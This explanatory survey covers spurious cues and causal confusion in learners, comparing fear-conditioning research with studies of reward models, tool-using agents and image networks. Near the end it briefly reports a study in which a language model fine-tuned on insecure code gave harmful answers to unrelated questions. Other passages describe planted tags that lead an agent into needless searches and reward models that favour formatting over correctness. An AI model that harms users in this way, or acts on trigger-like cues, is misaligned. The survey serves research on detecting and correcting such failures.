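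*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines which ties help most. A model learns nothing from a tie if it already rates the two answers equally, so the researchers picked the ties where its ratings differed most. With 500 ties on a similar hotel task, accuracy under a reversed correlation was 92.1% with this selection and 74.6% with ties picked at random. On a task where safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. A few ties can make matters worse, because changing the weight on one spurious feature affects the others.

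All of these experiments used artificial correlations so that the researchers could measure them, and the language model was very small by current standards. The researchers have not yet tested tie training on natural biases such as wordiness or flattery. The method also needs someone to judge which answers are equally good. A judge who likes long answers may rate a long answer equal to a better short one, and training on that tie would teach the model to overlook the difference in quality.

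A discussion of the method under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose developers can observe only whether an answer looks good after a careful check, not whether it is good. Ties chosen by careful checking can then reduce the credit for looking good at a glance, but they can't teach the model to distinguish good answers from ones that only pass the careful check.

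### Will more data and larger models solve the problem?

In 2022, some AI safety researchers argued that models would still get causes wrong even if they were made ever larger and trained on more recorded data. Their example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days. When the person wears shorts, the chance of ice cream is 90% in sunshine and 25% otherwise. A model trained on data that includes the shorts but not the weather has to learn an average of the two probabilities.

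In a place where 80% of shorts days are sunny, the correct average for shorts days is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. In a place where only 20% are sunny, it is 0.38. A model trained equally on both places, without knowing which records came from which, will predict about 0.58 and be wrong in both. More records from either place won't fix this. The model's predictions may also suggest that getting people to wear shorts would sell more ice cream.

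The argument's proponents added that developers train models to predict recorded text and then use them to act. The models' actions lead to situations that differ from the recordings, as with the network that waits for its own brake light. The proponents thought this mismatch might limit how well models reason with human concepts more than it limits how capable they become. They left open whether a smaller amount of later training, especially on the model's own actions, would fix the problem.

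The main reply is that much text, unlike a record of shorts and ice cream, explains causes, including why correlation isn't causation. People learn most of their science from books without running the experiments, so a model might do the same and apply what it has learned to its own actions. A related reply is that predicting text well requires knowing both causes and spurious correlations, so a model would learn both. A network might also infer that something unmentioned, such as sunshine, causes several things it has read about.

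Sceptics answer that a model could learn to talk about causes as people do without using that knowledge when it acts. They add that a model can't confirm a guess about a hidden cause without an experiment, or at least some information about where its data came from.

#### What the recent evidence adds

The small network in the tie-training experiments supports the claim about data, since 64 times as many comparisons left its accuracy unchanged. But that network had not been trained on text, so it doesn't test the reply. The hotel experiment tests the reply a little better. The language model still chose correctly 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed, while a model that relied entirely on the irrelevant details would have been wrong nearly every time. The language model's earlier training on text may have protected it, but the hotel training may also have been too short to teach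 it to ignore price and distance.

The tool-use study offers evidence for both sides. Before its additional training, the model searched the web on at most 0.4% of maths questions, with or without a tag. It had apparently learned from text, and from the training that made it a chatbot, that a search engine is little use for algebra. After additional training on just 1,000 questions, it searched on up to 40% of tagged maths questions, so a model can evidently have the right knowledge and still learn to act on the wrong cue.

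That additional training also let the agent act and learn from the results, a possible solution according to the 2022 argument. Acting didn't help, because the agent never encountered a tagged maths question, and even if it had, it would not have been penalised for a needless search. Policy confounding involves much the same problem, since an agent's own habits keep it from seeing the evidence against a cue.

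Knowledge from text may even have made the mistake more likely. The wording of two of the three tags that worked suggested looking something up. The third, the answer-format instruction, doesn't mention searching, but it is common in systems that look up documents before answering. The model probably learned these associations from text. Code tags in the same position had almost no effect.

These experiments don't show what happens with larger models. Tien and colleagues found that larger reward models could make the confusion worse, but even those were small networks trained only on robot data. The language models in the newer experiments had about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and neither group compared models of different sizes on the same task. Repeating the tag experiment with the same 1,000 questions on a range of larger models would test this fairly directly.

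## Testing which cue a learner relies on

As long as the family lights the stove only under cloudy skies, a child who has credited the stove and a child who has credited the clouds will flinch on the same afternoons, so watching them for longer won't reveal which of them made the mistake.

Developers usually test a neural network on examples set aside from the data they collected for training, so a spurious cue that predicts the right answer in training also predicts it in the test. Suppose the cue agrees with the right answer in 990 of 1,000 test examples. A network that follows only the cue scores 99%, while a network that ignores the cue but gets 3% of examples wrong for other reasons scores 97%. The networks differ sharply only on the ten examples where the cue misleads, because the first gets all of them wrong and the second gets nearly all of them right.

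### Crossing the cues

The basic test is to present every combination of the cues and record the learner's response to each. If the sky can be cloudy or sunny and a hot stove can be present or absent, there are four combinations. The table shows which of them would frighten a child, depending on what the child has learned.

| What the child fears | Clouds, hot stove | Clouds, no stove | Sun, hot stove | Sun, no stove |
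|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stove | Afraid | Calm | Afraid | Calm |
| The clouds | Afraid | Afraid | Calm | Calm |
| Either one | Afraid | Afraid | Afraid | Calm |
| Only the two together | Afraid | Calm | Calm | Calm |

All four children behave alike in the outer columns, which are the only combinations they have met, so only the middle columns distinguish them. A graded response, such as how long a child hesitates, can also show how the child has divided credit between the cues. If a child hesitates for 10, 6, 5 and 1 seconds in the four cases, the clouds add 5 seconds with or without the stove, and the stove adds 4 seconds whether or not it is cloudy.

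Each test also teaches an animal or person something. A cloudy afternoon without a stove is an extinction trial, so an experimenter should test different children on different combinations, or count only the first response. A trained network doesn't have this problem if developers keep its parameters fixed during the test.

The missing combinations may already exist in the data in small numbers. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses them to screen networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. *UNMASK* takes examples where such a cue appears but its usual answer is wrong, and checks whether the network gives that answer more often than it does in examples without the cue. A higher rate doesn't establish that the network relies on the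 word "never", because sentences that contain it may also differ from other sentences in other words.

### The same input with and without the cue

Changing only the cue, as Yang and colleagues did with their search tags, removes that doubt.

Suppose an agent searches the web on 25% of 200 questions with a tag and 5% of 200 questions without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval for it is

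0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.20 ± 0.07

or about 13 to 27 points. With only 20 questions in each arm, the same rates would give an interval from −1 to 41 points, which is consistent with no effect at all. Using the same 200 questions in both arms can help, because differences between the questions then cancel. If every question that triggers a search without the tag also triggers one with it, the interval narrows to about 14 to 26 points.

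The tester also needs to know how the change affects a learner trained without the cue. A strange label might make any agent search more, so Yang's group also tested agents trained without the tags.

Removing a cue from an ordinary sentence takes some rewriting. Ravuru and Srivastava use the language model GPT-4o to rewrite each example without the cue while keeping its meaning. A program checks that the cue is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is the same. The researchers count the cue as used if removing it lowers the probability the network gives to the associated answer by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

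Researchers tested ten cues that predicted the answer in the training data. A network called BERT relied on nine of them, and a similar one, RoBERTa, relied on six. Neither used the cue in which "always" or "every" appears in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although this pattern makes the odds of a contradiction ten times as high. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on a cue.

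In film reviews, removing words that predicted the verdict had no detectable effect in any of the 13 cases the researchers could test. They had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the network has to judge. The rewritten reviews kept that sentiment, so a network that recognises it in different wording should give the same answer.

The method depends on the quality of the rewrites. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the original correct answer. A rewrite can also change more than the cue, and when several cues occurred together the researchers removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

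### Conflict and suppression

Vision researchers have often set cues against each other. In an influential experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Image networks tended to classify the pictures by texture and people by shape, which led many researchers to conclude that such networks are biased towards texture.

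Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the pictures favoured texture, because it covered the background as well as the object and brought colours and pieces of outline with it. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice also measures which cue a learner prefers, and a learner may prefer a cue even if it could perform almost as well without it.

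Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time. ResNet50, a standard image network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet50 trained with newer methods kept 62%.

The two changes weren't equally strong, however. By the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the shuffling removes more than 80% of the shape. The network may depend on texture more than the 80% suggests. Shuffled pictures are also unlike anything in the training data, with false edges wherever two pieces meet, so some of the lost accuracy may come from this strangeness rather than the missing shape.

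### Altering an agent's world

An agent that acts over many steps meets far too many situations for anyone to test every cue in each. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, describe a method that concentrates on the most important ones:

1. Find the critical situations, which are those that the agent's value function rates at least as highly as every situation one action away. They tend to come just before a large reward.
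2. Train a set of comparison policies that each see only some of the features. De Haan's method of hiding features at random lets a single network learn them all.
3. In each critical situation, set one feature to a different value. Keep the altered version only if the agent has rarely or never met it. (Under the setting they used, this means at most once in a sample of the agent's experience.)
4. Run the agent and the comparison policies from there for a few steps. If the agent does badly and a comparison policy does much better, flag the situation and propose that policy's features.

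The method uses comparison policies because an alteration can make the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. In that case every policy fails, and the method flags nothing.

Gajcin and Dusparic first tested ReCCoVER on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the agent came to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical situations, tried about nine alterations in each, and flagged four, all at the moment of dropping the passenger off, one for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

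In the second test, the agent drove behind another car towards a traffic light. The researchers scrambled the colour of the light in training, and the agent learned to copy the car ahead. ReCCoVER found two critical situations and flagged the one at the light. When the other car ran a red light, the agent followed it, while another policy, which couldn't see what the car was doing, stopped. That policy would be unsafe elsewhere, because a driver needs to know what the car ahead is doing. The proposal to ignore the car therefore applied only at a red light. After the researchers retrained the agents on the proposed features, ReCCoVER flagged nothing in either test environment.

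These cases are easy because the researchers had planted both mistakes and knew which features to expect. They compared only four of the 32 possible feature sets in the taxi world and three of the 64 in the traffic world. With 30 features, there would be about a billion possible sets. The researchers also worked out by hand which part of the world each flag applied to. The method can miss a mistake that matters in an ordinary situation, and it identifies critical situations with the agent's own value function, which may also be wrong.

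De Haan and colleagues report that, after trying different policies in the real task tens of times, their imitators performed almost as well as one that had never seen the spurious cue. That many attempts are practical in a video game, but less so in a car.

### Attribution and ablation

Feature attribution scores each feature of an input by how much it contributed to a particular output. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most. Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and takes the scores from that model's weights.

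Suppose a network predicts burns with the formula 0.8 × clouds + 0.2 × stove, where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. On a cloudy afternoon with the stove lit, an attribution method gives the clouds a score of 0.8 and the stove 0.2. These scores accurately measure how much each cue influences the network's output, but not whether the cue causes burns. Someone who already knows about stoves has to recognise the clouds' influence as an error.

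Researchers can check an attribution method by planting a cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures, some with a small patch added. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of ships, the network increasingly classified them as dogs. Their method looks for the pixels in the training pictures that most influenced such an error. A larger share of those pixels fell inside the patch when the patch had been more common in training, so a rare cue may be harder to find this way.

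Ablation removes a feature and measures how much the output changes. In the burn formula, removing the clouds lowers the prediction by 0.8, which matches the attribution score. But ablation can miss a cue that has a backup. If either the stove or the clouds alone is enough to frighten a child, the child stays afraid when only one is removed, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The crossed test avoids this error because it includes a sunny day without a stove, when both cues are absent.

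### Features inside the network

Researchers can also look for the cue in a network's internal activity. This activity is hard to interpret directly because many concepts overlap in the same units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Some of these features are recognisable, such as one that responds to the symbols for bold type.

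In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal features that make reward models favour attractive formatting. They generated 500 answers with headings, lists and bold type, and plain versions with the same wording. They ranked the features by how strongly and consistently each responded to the formatting, set the top ten to zero, and tested six reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers. The figures below are averages over the six models.

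| Which answer has the better formatting | Accuracy before | Accuracy with ten features removed |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Before the ablation, accuracy was 42 points lower when the wrong answer had the better formatting than when the right one did. Afterwards the gap was about 30 points, so the ten features account for roughly 30% of the effect. The rest presumably came from features the researchers left in place.

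Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers of each network, because the autoencoders described the later layers poorly. This limit could explain part of the remaining gap. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in image networks are spread over all the layers. The early layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious cue, and the later ones by losing information about the real cue.

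*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides the training pictures by whether they contain the cue and picks the features that are more active in those that do. If the cue usually accompanies the right answer, some of these features may represent the answer, and removing those would hurt the model's performance.

*SAEBench* (2025) scores such removals. The researchers train a simple classifier on data in which, for example, gender and profession go together, then remove 10 or 20 features related to gender. They measure its accuracy on balanced data before and after the removal, and compare it with that of a classifier trained on profession alone. If the first classifier's accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, and the second scores 95%, the removal has recovered 21 of the 35 lost points, or 60%.

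#### How accurately can internal features reveal a problem?

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports much higher accuracy on a related task. The researchers paraphrased pairs of answers until a reward model reversed its preference, then trained a classifier to tell the paraphrased pairs from the originals. On one reward model and one set of safety questions, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, but only 50.9% of the time, about chance, using the raw internal activity.

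This classifier detects that someone has altered the text, but doesn't identify the cue that misled the reward model. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the classifier may partly be detecting GPT-4o's style. Paraphrases that left the preference unchanged would be a useful comparison.

Identifying a spurious feature from its description may be harder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a language model read descriptions of the internal features that simple classifiers relied on and ranked the features by how relevant they seemed. The researchers removed the ones it considered spurious and concluded that spurious correlations weren't the main reason these classifiers failed on new kinds of data. A feature that represents the right thing can also stop working when the data changes.

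Internal inspection also has the problem that the child had with the clouds and the stove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the recorded activity, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. The researcher still has to find or make examples in which one feature occurs without the other.

### Which stage of training taught the cue

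A developer who has found a spurious cue may want to know when the network learned it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how the finished model would have behaved without the updates from one stage of its training:

effect of a stage = performance of the final model − performance of a model trained without that stage

Retraining the model without each training stage in turn would show how that stage affected performance, but takes a lot of computing. The AA-Score estimates the effect from the change that each update made to the parameters. It approximates how later updates would have shrunk or enlarged that change, then multiplies the result by how sensitive the model's performance is to the parameters.

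Suppose a model has a single parameter. An update raises it by 0.5, and each later update shrinks the resulting difference by a fifth. After ten more updates, the remaining difference is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.054. If performance rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter, the update's score is about 3 × 0.054 ≈ 0.16. A stage's score is the sum of its updates' scores.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to CelebA, a set of photographs in which blonde hair correlates with gender. They trained a network to recognise blonde hair, divided its training into ten stages, and scored each stage by how much it helped the network's answers match the person's gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of gender by 0.113, which means the typical probability the network gave to the matching answer fell by about 11%. Skipping the lowest-scoring stage instead raised the log-likelihood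 by 0.086, which is an increase of about 9% in that probability.

The results were similar on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of race, gender or religion correlate with toxicity. Skipping the three highest-scoring stages made a language model's toxicity ratings correlate less with those mentions, and skipping the two stages with negative scores made them correlate more.

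The stages evidently differed, and the scores predicted the direction of each change. But because blonde hair and gender are correlated, the predictions of a network that became worse at recognising hair would also match gender less closely. Testing the retrained network on each combination of hair colour and gender would show whether it relied less on gender or had just learned less.

The accuracy of the estimates also varied by stage. In separate experiments with three training stages, the estimates' correlation with actual retraining results ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 on CelebA and from 0.86 to 0.98 on CivilComments. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with the number of updates after the stage began, so early stages are the hardest to judge.

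The method requires a detailed record of training and labels for the suspected cue. It works best when the cause is concentrated in one part of training. When the researchers spread deliberately corrupted examples evenly through training, the scores were less useful for finding them. A cue that accompanied the right answer throughout training would also be hard to trace to a particular stage.

### Cues that nobody suspected

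Most of these tests start from a cue that someone already suspects. To find new candidates, Ravuru and Srivastava show a language model some training examples without their labels and ask it for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. They keep the patterns that predict an answer in two separate parts of the data. On CivilComments, this method found ten cues, which covered six of the eight identity groups labeled in the dataset but not men or women. The search misses any cue that is hard to write as a simple rule, such as a topic or a writing style.

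*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a method for detecting learned shortcuts. The researchers planted five spurious cues in recordings, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The method clearly identified three of the four, but identified the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It found no shortcuts in classifiers that hadn't learned one. Four cases are too few for a reliable error rate, and planted cues may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

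Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the cue in the changes that additional training makes to a network's weights. One of their examples is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model on insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It didn't when the same code was presented as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the model had learned both the coding task and the malicious character of whoever seemed to be writing the code.

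They assume that such a character pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The strongest single direction in the weight changes should then be the spurious one. With enough examples, they prove that its match with the true spurious direction is at least

1 − 2t / (s√r)

where 1 is a perfect match, t and s are the strengths of the task's push and the spurious push, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the task's push is a fifth as strong and spread over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task has four directions, the guarantee falls to 0. The method therefore suits a spurious factor that dominates the training, and can miss a weaker one. The strongest direction might also belong to the task itself, so someone still has to inspect it.

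Even a suspected cue may be impossible to vary alone. To test whether a reward model favours long answers, a developer could add detail to a short one, but the detail might make the answer better. Padding it with repetition would make it worse. In either case, the developer couldn't tell how much of any change in score was due to length rather than quality.

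## Correcting an association that has already been learned

A child who has learned to fear clouds will stop flinching at them after enough grey days pass without harm. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the clouds' value has then fallen to about zero and the mistaken association is gone. But in animals and people, an extinguished fear often returns even though the cue has never again been paired with the outcome, so some of the association remains after extinction.

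Fear sometimes returns just because time has passed, which is called spontaneous recovery. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives the outcome alone, such as a shock without the tone. In renewal, it returns when the animal meets the cue outside the place where extinction happened. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* notes that this can be the place where the fear was first learned or somewhere new. A child who stops fearing clouds on a seaside holiday may fear them again back home, or after a burn from an iron.

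Spontaneous recovery in people depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *The impact of distal stress*, about 110 people again rated the cue as frightening, expected a shock and startled more, but their skin conductance showed no return of fear. Recovery was no stronger two weeks after extinction than one day after. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 242 articles, most of which tested people after about a day. The methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results.

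### Filing the harmless days under a new cause

If extinction doesn't erase the old association, the learner must be storing the harmless experiences separately. Gershman and colleagues, in *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), propose that a learner groups its experiences under latent causes, hidden conditions that it assumes produce what it observes. The child might assign the burns to one cause, such as "when the stove is in use", and the harmless cloudy days to another. Each cause has its own associations between cues and outcomes.

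On each occasion, the learner estimates which latent cause is active. It favours causes that have been active often and recently, and those that predicted what has just happened. It then updates each cause's associations in proportion to the probability that the cause is active, using a rule much like Rescorla and Wagner's. A prediction error can therefore either change an old association or lead the learner to infer that a different cause is active, which protects the old association from change.

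A simplified calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose the child has attributed ten burns to one cause, and gives that cause ten times the prior weight of an unknown new one. A harmless day has a probability of 0.5 under the new cause, and the learning rate is 0.3. The table shows the effect of a single harmless day, depending on how strongly the old cause predicted a burn.

| Old cause's predicted chance of a burn | Probability that the old cause is active, after a harmless day | Fall in the old cause's prediction |
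|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 91% | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 17% | 0.05 |

The old association changes most when the child moderately expects a burn. If the child is nearly certain of a burn, a harmless day is so surprising that the child attributes it to something new, and the old prediction barely changes. If the child hardly expects a burn, there is little error to learn from.

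The theory also explains why fear returns. A reminder shock is evidence that the dangerous cause is active again. Fear also returns with time because of how the learner weights old memories. Suppose each cause's weight is one divided by the number of days since it was last active, and that the burns ended two days ago and the harmless days one day ago. The dangerous cause then has a weight of 1/2 and the harmless cause a weight of 1, so the probability of the dangerous cause is 33%. Thirty days later the weights are 1/32 and 1/31, and that probability has risen to 49%. The theory implies that fear can never return completely, but Gershman's group acknowledge a few experiments in which it seemed to.

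Monfils and colleagues, working with rats, and Schiller and colleagues, working with people, presented a feared cue once, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then began ordinary extinction. Fear was weaker at a later test than after extinction without the early reminder. This result is especially puzzling for the older theories because the reminder was just one more presentation of the cue without a shock. The 2017 theory explains the effect by what happens during the wait. A single harmless presentation isn't enough to suggest a new cause, so the animal attributes it to the old one. The animal then goes over the experience several times during the wait, which weakens the old association and makes the following harmless trials less surprising.

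### Removing the shocks gradually

If large errors lead the learner to infer a new cause, making the errors smaller might prevent this. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, before the full theory appeared. They paired a tone with a foot shock three times, then played the tone 24 times to each rat the next day. Rats in the standard group received no more shocks. In the gradual group, a shock followed tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. In the reverse group, a shock followed tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent before stopping. No group received shocks during the last nine tones.

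The researchers tested 47 rats after 30 days. They gave another 32 rats two shocks without the tone on the day after extinction and tested them a day later. The table shows the percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent frozen.

| Extinction | Last four tones, first experiment | 30 days later | Last four tones, second experiment | After the reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
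| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The difference after the reminder shocks is large, although the standard group had only eight rats. The difference after 30 days is much smaller. The comparison with the reverse group is the most useful because both groups received five shocks and only the timing differed.

Gershman, Jones and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2021) removed one rat included by mistake and reported that, in a test the day after extinction, freezing had risen in the gradual and reverse groups but not in the standard group. If gradual extinction simply weakened the original memory, fear shouldn't have risen the next day and then fallen a month later. The next-day test also gave every rat four more harmless tones, which may have contributed to the later fall.

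The latent-cause theory that inspired the experiment did not predict its results. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* that the original version assumed each cause produced shocks at a fixed rate. Under that assumption, it makes no difference when the five shocks occur within the 24 trials, so the gradual and reverse groups should have behaved alike. To make the model predict a difference, Song and colleagues had to assume, among other things, that rats give more weight to recent trials and that between sessions they settle on the single most likely grouping of past events. Even then, the model predicted too large a fall in fear for both groups. Because they chose these assumptions knowing the results, the improved fit only weakly supports the theory.

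The revised model did make a new prediction, that gradually weakening the shocks would also work. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, tested this in six experiments guided by a related model. After conditioning rats with 0.8-milliamp shocks, they lowered the shocks to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days before playing the tone alone. Across all six experiments, 46 rats treated this way and 47 given standard extinction froze about equally at the end of extinction, but the first group froze less two or three weeks later. Other rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order, or went straight to the weakest, did not show this benefit. Most groups had eight rats, and the benefit did not reach significance on every test.

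The advantage reversed in two of the experiments: fear recovered more after the gradual procedure than after the standard one when extinction took place in a different chamber from the original shocks or began three weeks after them. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the change of place or time surprised the rats enough to make them infer a new cause, and that the gradual group then linked several days of shocks to that cause too. This is a serious limitation for treatment, because a therapist usually meets a patient long after the frightening event and in a different place.

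Gradual extinction has worked less well in people. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested it on 31 participants, using puffs of air instead of shocks. The gradual group startled less than the standard group at the final test, but the groups didn't differ in skin conductance or in how much they expected the air puff. Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, point out that the difference in startle was already present when extinction ended. They also cite three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 339 people in total, that found no benefit. They also ran their own study of 108 participants, using the same schedule as the rat study, but people in the gradual and reverse groups never stopped fearing the cue, so the researchers couldn't test whether fear returned. They think these participants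 may have noticed the pattern of shocks and kept expecting the next one.

### Learning about the clouds on a sunny day

Extinction and its gradual version both require the learner to meet the cue again. But a child who partly blames the clouds for a burn could also revise that belief after being burned on a sunny day. If the stove alone is enough to cause a burn, there is little reason to blame the clouds. Psychologists call this kind of change retrospective revaluation. They call it backward blocking when a cue loses credit because the cue it appeared with turns out to be enough to produce the outcome.

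*Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* describes how Chapman demonstrated the effect in people. Participants first saw two pairs of cues, A with B and C with D, each followed by the same outcome. They then saw A alone with the outcome and C alone without it. Although B and D were not shown again, participants afterwards rated B as a weaker predictor than D. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* also reports backward blocking in people learning visual regularities.

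The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this, because a burn on a sunny day leaves the value of the absent clouds unchanged. Van Hamme and Wasserman solved this problem by giving absent cues a negative learning rate. If the stove and the clouds each have a value of 0.5 and the negative rate is −0.1, the sunny burn lowers the clouds' value by 0.1 × 0.5, to 0.45. However, the rule doesn't explain why the rate should be negative.

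The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities from noisy measurements, gives a reason. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* applies it to conditioning. A learner of this kind keeps an estimate of each cue's value, how uncertain that estimate is, and how the uncertainties are related. After a burn with both cues present, the learner knows roughly what the two values add up to but not how to divide the total. If one is higher than it thought, the other must be lower, so their covariance is negative. When the stove then appears alone,

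change in the clouds' value = [covariance of clouds and stove / (variance of stove + noise)] × prediction error

Suppose the values of the stove and the clouds both start at 0 with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. One burn with both cues present raises each value to 0.4, reduces each variance to 0.6 and gives a covariance of −0.4. The next burn happens on a sunny day. The learner predicts 0.4 from the stove alone, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The stove's value rises to 0.73. The clouds' value changes by −0.4/1.1 × 0.6 ≈ −0.22, to 0.18, even though the learner has not seen another cloudy day.

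The Kalman filter also sensibly limits the effect when the learner is already fairly certain about a cue. If a child has seen many cloudy days without a stove, the covariance between clouds and stove is close to zero, so the sunny burn changes the clouds' value little. Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule would lower that value anyway if the child still expected clouds whenever the stove was lit. However, the Kalman filter needs more memory because the learner must keep a covariance for every pair of cues.

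Retrospective revaluation doesn't show that people use either method. They might remember how often the outcome followed each combination of cues and compare the frequencies when asked, without using prediction errors. A theory of extinction also may not explain retrospective revaluation. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* reports that the 2017 latent-cause model fails to produce backward blocking, and that the paper's own model produces it by learning about the difference between the two cues.

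### Changing what a network learns from

A neural network trained on a single example has the same limitation as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If the input for "clouds" is zero, the error doesn't change any of the weights attached directly to that input. But developers usually train a network on the same stored examples many times. After a few burns on sunny days, the network is trained again on the old burns from cloudy days, which lowers the clouds' value. Repetition thus has the same effect as the Kalman filter's use of covariances, provided that the stored data includes burns on sunny days.

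When examples that break the association are rare, developers can give them more weight in training. Suppose 1,000 photographs of birds include 475 water birds over water, 475 land birds over land, and 25 of each kind over the wrong background. A network that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. If developers give each of the 50 exceptions 19 times the usual weight, all four combinations count equally and the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. This works only if developers suspect the background in advance and have it labelled in every photograph. The network may also memorise the 50 exceptions, and reweighting cannot make up for a combination that is missing from the data.

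Statisticians use a similar calculation to correct for a confounder. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

P(R | s, do(a)) = Σ P(R | s, a, z) × P(z | s)

where R is the reward, s is the situation, a is the action, z is the confounder and the sum covers all its values. The left side is the chance of the reward if someone chose the action without regard to z. Their example is a hospital where doctors give an aggressive treatment mainly to patients who seem severely ill, so the treatment looks harmful in the records even if it helps.

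Suppose half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. In the records, 58% of treated patients recover and 70% of untreated ones do, a contingency of −0.12. The formula weights each group as half severe and half mild, which changes the recovery rates to 70% and 55% and the contingency to +0.15. This calculation works only if someone recorded how ill the patients were. For cases without such records, da Costa Cunha and colleagues propose a method that uses proxies, which are measurable variables related to the confounder, and report that it obtained 65% more reward under confounding.

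A different approach needs no label for the spurious cue. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Their method trains the agent more often on the transitions (single steps of experience) it is uncertain about. They expect an agent that relies on a spurious cue to be unsure about steps where that cue and the true one disagree.

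If 100 of 10,000 recorded steps break the correlation, a random batch of 100 contains one of them on average. If sampling by the agent's uncertainty makes each of those steps 20 times as likely to be chosen, a batch contains about 17. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary random sampling also reduced the confusion as training went on, but favoring uncertain steps did so much more efficiently. This works only if the recordings contain such exceptions and the agent is unsure about them, and it may be just as unsure about steps that are merely noisy.

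### Restricting what a network looks at

If the data can't separate the cues, a person can specify which ones the network should use. *GABRIL* (2025) does this for imitation learning, using recordings of where human experts looked while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator. During training, it adds a penalty that encourages the network to focus on the same parts of the image. In tests on these tasks, it improved on plain imitation learning by more than the other methods its developers compared.

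Gaze is convenient because the demonstrator provides it without naming any causes. It is an imperfect guide because a driver may glance at an irrelevant dashboard light, or notice a pedestrian without looking directly at them. Gaze also can't separate two cues in the same place, such as an object's shape and its texture.

The most direct remedy is to keep the spurious cue out of the policy's input. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built a version of PPO, the training method in the maze experiments, that ignores spurious features by design. They tested it on three variants of CartPole with added spurious features. CartPole is a simple task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They report a "gap reduction" of 99.8–100%.

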